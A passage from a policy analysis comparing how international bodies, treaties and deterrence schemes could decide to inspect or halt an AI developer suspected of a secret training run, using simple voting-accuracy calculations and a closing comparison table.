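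Public promises can still have some legal effect. The US Federal Trade Commission, whose members decide by majority vote, can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. This would work better for a specific promise about training runs than for a promise to be prudent.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a stronger agreement. He hopes the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, will ratify a global AI agreement in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The G20 decides by consensus and formally has 21 members. If each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a given clause, all would accept it only 11% of the time. Negotiators can improve those odds by rewording clauses and trading favours, but a clause that let a majority halt one country's developer would probably be among the first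 they dropped.

### The European Commission decides alone

The European Union's AI Act is the only existing arrangement covered here that gives an outside body legal power over A. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model (Article 90). The Commission can then demand documents (Article 91), test the model itself (Article 92) and require A to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market (Article 93). It can also fine A up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

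The experts' alert can start an inquiry but can't force the Commission to act. The member states sit on a board that the Commission informs or consults, but they don't vote on the case. A decision needs a majority of the Commission's members, or 14 of 27. A's rivals have no vote, and France couldn't veto a decision against a French developer. A can defend itself before the Commission fines it, and can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

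Letting the Commission decide avoids vetoes and biased rivals, but the Commission both investigates and judges. If it acted as one voter who is right 80% of the time, it would act against 20% of innocent developers, compared with 3.3% under a rule requiring four votes from seven independent voters. For a halt, the average loss per case would be 0.28, compared with 0.05 under the four-vote rule and 0.45 from never acting. The Commission could do better than a single voter by consulting several experts separately before it decides.

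Its powers may also not cover a secret training run. The example council's ceiling of 24 million chip-hours is about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations if A uses Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their theoretical speed. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. So A could violate the Act just by staying silent. But the Act covers models that companies offer in the EU, so if A kept the new model for its own use in America, the Commission would probably have no case.

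A single decision-maker can also be slow. The Commission has similar powers over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. It opened its first formal case under that law, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. A forbidden training run takes 50 days, and Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act don't let the Commission halt one provisionally while it decides.

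The fine might not deter A either. If A had annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, so a secret run worth $1 billion to A would be profitable even if the Commission caught every violation. Losing the European market could cost A much more than the fine.

### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

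An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would appoint the head of a technical body, set the budget, approve inspections and decide on violations. All of its "proactive" decisions need consensus, which MIRI's *Summary* calls "unanimous consensus". Companies have no vote, so A's rivals can't halt it for profit. But A's home government has half the votes, and the articles on voting and disputes don't require an accused member to step aside.

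A's declared data centres would be the easier part of the case. Inspectors would already have access to them, and according to MIRI's summary, a facility must shut down if inspectors can't verify what its chips are doing. A's gap of 30 million chip-hours might be enough to require a shutdown, even without a finding that A had trained a forbidden model. Presumably the technical body would decide whether the gap was serious, and either power could veto its decision.

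Suppose instead that China suspects a hidden site in the United States. The American government has 36 hours to acknowledge China's complaint and five days to explain. If China still isn't satisfied, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. If both members agree, inspectors must get access within 24 hours. They could be at the site in about a week, but only if the United States votes to have its own territory inspected, and the draft sets no deadline for that vote.

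Even after a vote in favour, the inspectors still need the accused's approval, although lists agreed in advance should limit delays. A country also does not have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its default, so an inspection goes ahead only if nobody on the Council objects.

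Requiring two members to agree suits some decisions better than others. Suppose each member judges independently and is right 80% of the time, and the prior is 5%.

| Judgement of the two members | Probability of guilt | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Both think A guilty | 46% | Inspection and provisional halt |
| They disagree | 5% | Inspection only |
| Both think A innocent | 0.3% | Nothing |

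The draft uses the same rule for inspections, provisional halts and lasting sanctions such as exclusion, but they call for different ones. An inspection makes sense above about 2%, so one vote should be enough to order it. Two votes are right for a provisional halt, but they don't reach the 75% needed for a lasting sanction. The Council should have further evidence, for instance from an inspection, before imposing one.

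These figures assume that the United States judges its own developer honestly. If it always votes to clear A, the Council never acts against A. A French developer would have no such protection, because France wouldn't have a vote. France also couldn't block amendments to the treaty, since they take effect when the Council's members agree. Adding France to the Council would give French developers the same protection as American ones, and would make consensus harder to reach.

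### Permission and pauses under the draft treaty

A developer that wants to train a model between the two limits needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who must be present at the site. If each inspector is independently right 80% of the time, they stop 96% of dangerous runs and 36% of harmless ones. If the inspectors disagree, the developer has to stop rather than being allowed to continue.

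A covert breach avoids the inspectors altogether. The draft partly compensates for this by having the parties assume that any developer carrying out unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits was trying to create superintelligence. China would therefore have to show A's actions but not its intent.

The technical body can also order a pause when its monitoring of a declared run shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. The order takes effect without a Council vote and lasts until the body thinks the run can safely continue. But either Council member can veto the order, so the United States could restart A's run without China's agreement. Requiring both members to agree before a pause ends would protect better against a home government that favours its own developer, although China could then keep A's run paused.

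If waiting would be dangerous, the technical body's director-general can change the training limits immediately. The new limits expire after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Only a sitting director-general can do this, and the Council chooses the director-general by consensus. So either country could weaken the technical body by refusing to agree on a successor, as the United States did with World Trade Organization judges.

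The treaty's deadlines may be too slow to enforce its limits. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 20,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours, so A could pass the limit before the American government even had to acknowledge China's complaint. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin before models become dangerous, so a short violation wouldn't necessarily be a disaster. The low limit on unmonitored clusters also helps, because 16 H100s would need about two years for the same run, even at full speed.

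An accused state couldn't escape the limit simply by leaving the treaty, because it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters under supervision. A departing state is therefore supposed to lose the chips it needs to exceed the limit, unlike a developer that the example council excludes. But a state that was ready to break the treaty might also refuse to give up its chips.

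### Does acting alone cure the deadlock?

The draft gives a blocked accuser another option. Under Article XII, any member state with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, though it may wait until security permits.

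No vote comes before sabotage, so an American veto in the Council wouldn't make A safe. The threat of sabotage could also make the veto less attractive. Suppose an inspection would do an innocent United States 1 unit of harm, mostly by exposing secrets, and sabotage would do it 20. It should admit the inspectors if refusing would bring more than a 5% chance of sabotage. If it were hiding a forbidden run, an inspection might do it 15 units of harm, and it would admit the inspectors only if the chance of sabotage were above 75%. At a 50% chance, an innocent government would let the inspectors in and a guilty one would refuse. Refusal would then be much stronger evidence of guilt than usual, although an innocent government with military secrets at the site might refuse too.

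The threat of unilateral action works only if it is credible. China could probably damage a data centre in a small country without risking its own survival. But a strike on American territory could start a nuclear war, so the American government might reasonably expect China not to attempt one. Covert cyberattacks are a more credible threat, but they may only delay A. Unilateral action therefore helps least in disputes between the two powers on the Council, where the veto causes deadlock.

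Another weakness is that the draft sets similar evidence standards for an inspection ("credible information") and an attack ("credible evidence"), though a mistaken attack is far worse. If W were 300 and M were 10, the evidence threshold for an attack would be about 97%. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone would put M much higher and might attack on a small probability. "Credible" could describe either threshold, so each state would apply its own.

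When several states can act alone, the most alarmed one decides for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 article. If three states could sabotage A and each is independently right 80% of the time, then in 49% of cases where A is innocent, at least one state will wrongly believe it is guilty. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut that to 10%.

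The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards and can penalise a state that acted without good reason, but this also requires consensus. If China attacked A's data centre by mistake, it could block the finding against itself. If India did the same, the United States and China could condemn it. The Council's vote therefore restrains smaller states, though too late to help A, while the two powers can bypass it by acting unilaterally. Scher and colleagues seem to accept this, since they write that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. They also want the tight deadlines to persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting.

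### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter one another from seizing dominance through AI, much as nuclear powers deter one another from attacking. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and it involves no council. If one state made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting perhaps with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres.

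Under pure deterrence, a rival state that believed the accusation against A could disrupt the run within days, and nobody could veto that. A would have no chance to show anyone its records before the attack. Each state would also decide which projects are threatening enough to attack, so a developer could become a target without exceeding any agreed limit. The draft treaty at least specifies what counts as a violation and offers a way to ask questions first.

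One advantage of deterrence over every voting rule here is that it doesn't need A's home government to join anything. It is better understood as what states might do if there is no agreement or a council keeps failing to act. A council has to be more attractive than deterrence to the states best at sabotage.

### Weighted votes on the Intelsat model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) takes the satellite organisation as a model for a joint international project to build advanced AI. Such a project would leave fewer separate developers, but a member could still secretly build AI on its own, and the others would need a way to respond.

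Intelsat's early rules let the United States overcome European opposition to some decisions by waiting 60 days. Its permanent agreement, in force from 1973, was more balanced. Members' votes depended on how much they used the system, and none could cast more than 40% of the total. If the governors couldn't agree unanimously, an important decision needed the support of either four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. A member with 40% could block the first route alone but needed allies to block the second.

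The example council could adapt this by giving A's home government 40% of the votes and the other six members 10% each. A halt would pass with two thirds of the weighted votes, or with the support of any five of the seven members. If the home government supports the halt, three more members are enough. If it objects, five of the other six must agree. With honest members who are right 80% of the time, the council would catch 92% of breaches and halt 2% of innocent developers. If the home government always votes to clear A, the council would still catch 66% of breaches.

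A plain four-vote rule does better in both situations, catching 97% and 90%. The weighted rule might still be worth using if it brings in a government that would otherwise insist on a veto. For exclusion, the council should drop the first route, because the chance of guilt after four votes is only 17%.

A government that lost a vote in Intelsat still got the telephone service it wanted, but a government outvoted in an AI council might lose its leading company. Intelsat's example suggests that powerful states will accept limits on their voting weight, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept being outvoted on national security.

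### Pauses that need no vote, or leave it open

Developers considered joint pauses before any of these texts existed. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. The developers would study the danger, add safeguards and resume once they met certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor, and a legal duty. They saw antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

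Because everyone pauses, rivals can't win customers while A is idle, which gives them less reason to make false accusations. But a mistaken pause now harms five developers instead of one. If W rises from 1 to 5 and M stays at 9, the threshold rises from 10% to 36%, just above the 34% that the former employee's report provides. Testing five models also raises the chance of a false alarm. If tests wrongly fail each safe model 5% of the time, at least one of five fails in 23% of rounds.

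The scheme is poorly suited to a covert breach because it relies on the developer to run the tests and report the result. A shared auditor would help with models that A submits, but not with a run that A hides.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed later proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and recommended a conditional treaty. Developers that used more than a set amount of computation to train a model would face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

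This would replace A's rivals with technical staff who don't compete with it, though a government could still pressure its own institute. The main recommendation gives the network the power to order a pause but doesn't specify how its members should vote. If the network had seven members, each as accurate as those on the example council, letting any one of them order a pause would stop most safe runs, while requiring all seven to agree would fail to stop most dangerous ones.

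### The arrangements compared

In the table, "default" means what happens to A's run if nobody reaches a decision.

| Arrangement | Rule | Veto | Is the accused excluded? | Default | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A's own directors decide | In effect, A | No, only A decides | Run continues | Possibly a day, but no deadline |
| Paris Call | No known vote | In effect, A | Not applicable | Run continues | No timetable |
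| Dumfries House Principles | No known vote | In effect, A | Not applicable | Run continues | No timetable |
| EU AI Act | Majority of the Commission | None | Yes, but A can appeal | Run continues | Perhaps two years, judging by the X case |
| Draft treaty: challenge inspection | Consensus of the Council | Each Council member | No | No inspection | About a week, plus the time the Council takes to vote |
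| Draft treaty: permission for a declared run | Both powers' inspectors approve | Each power | No | Run can't start | No deadline |
| Draft treaty: pause of a declared run | Technical body decides | Each Council member can lift it | No | Run continues until the body orders a pause, which then lasts until lifted | Immediate |
| Draft treaty: Protective Actions | Any member state acts alone | None beforehand | Not applicable | Run continues unless a state acts | Immediate in an emergency |
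| Conditional treaty | Network of safety institutes, vote still to be settled | Still to be settled | Still to be settled | Still to be settled | Depends on the rule |
| Intelsat's permanent rules | Two thirds of weighted votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three | None for one member alone | No | Measure fails | Depends on when the board meets |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any capable state acts alone | None | Not applicable | Run continues unless a state acts | Possibly days |
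| Coordinated pausing | A failed test triggers the pause | None, but A can hide the result | Not applicable | Run continues until a test fails | As soon as A reports the failure |
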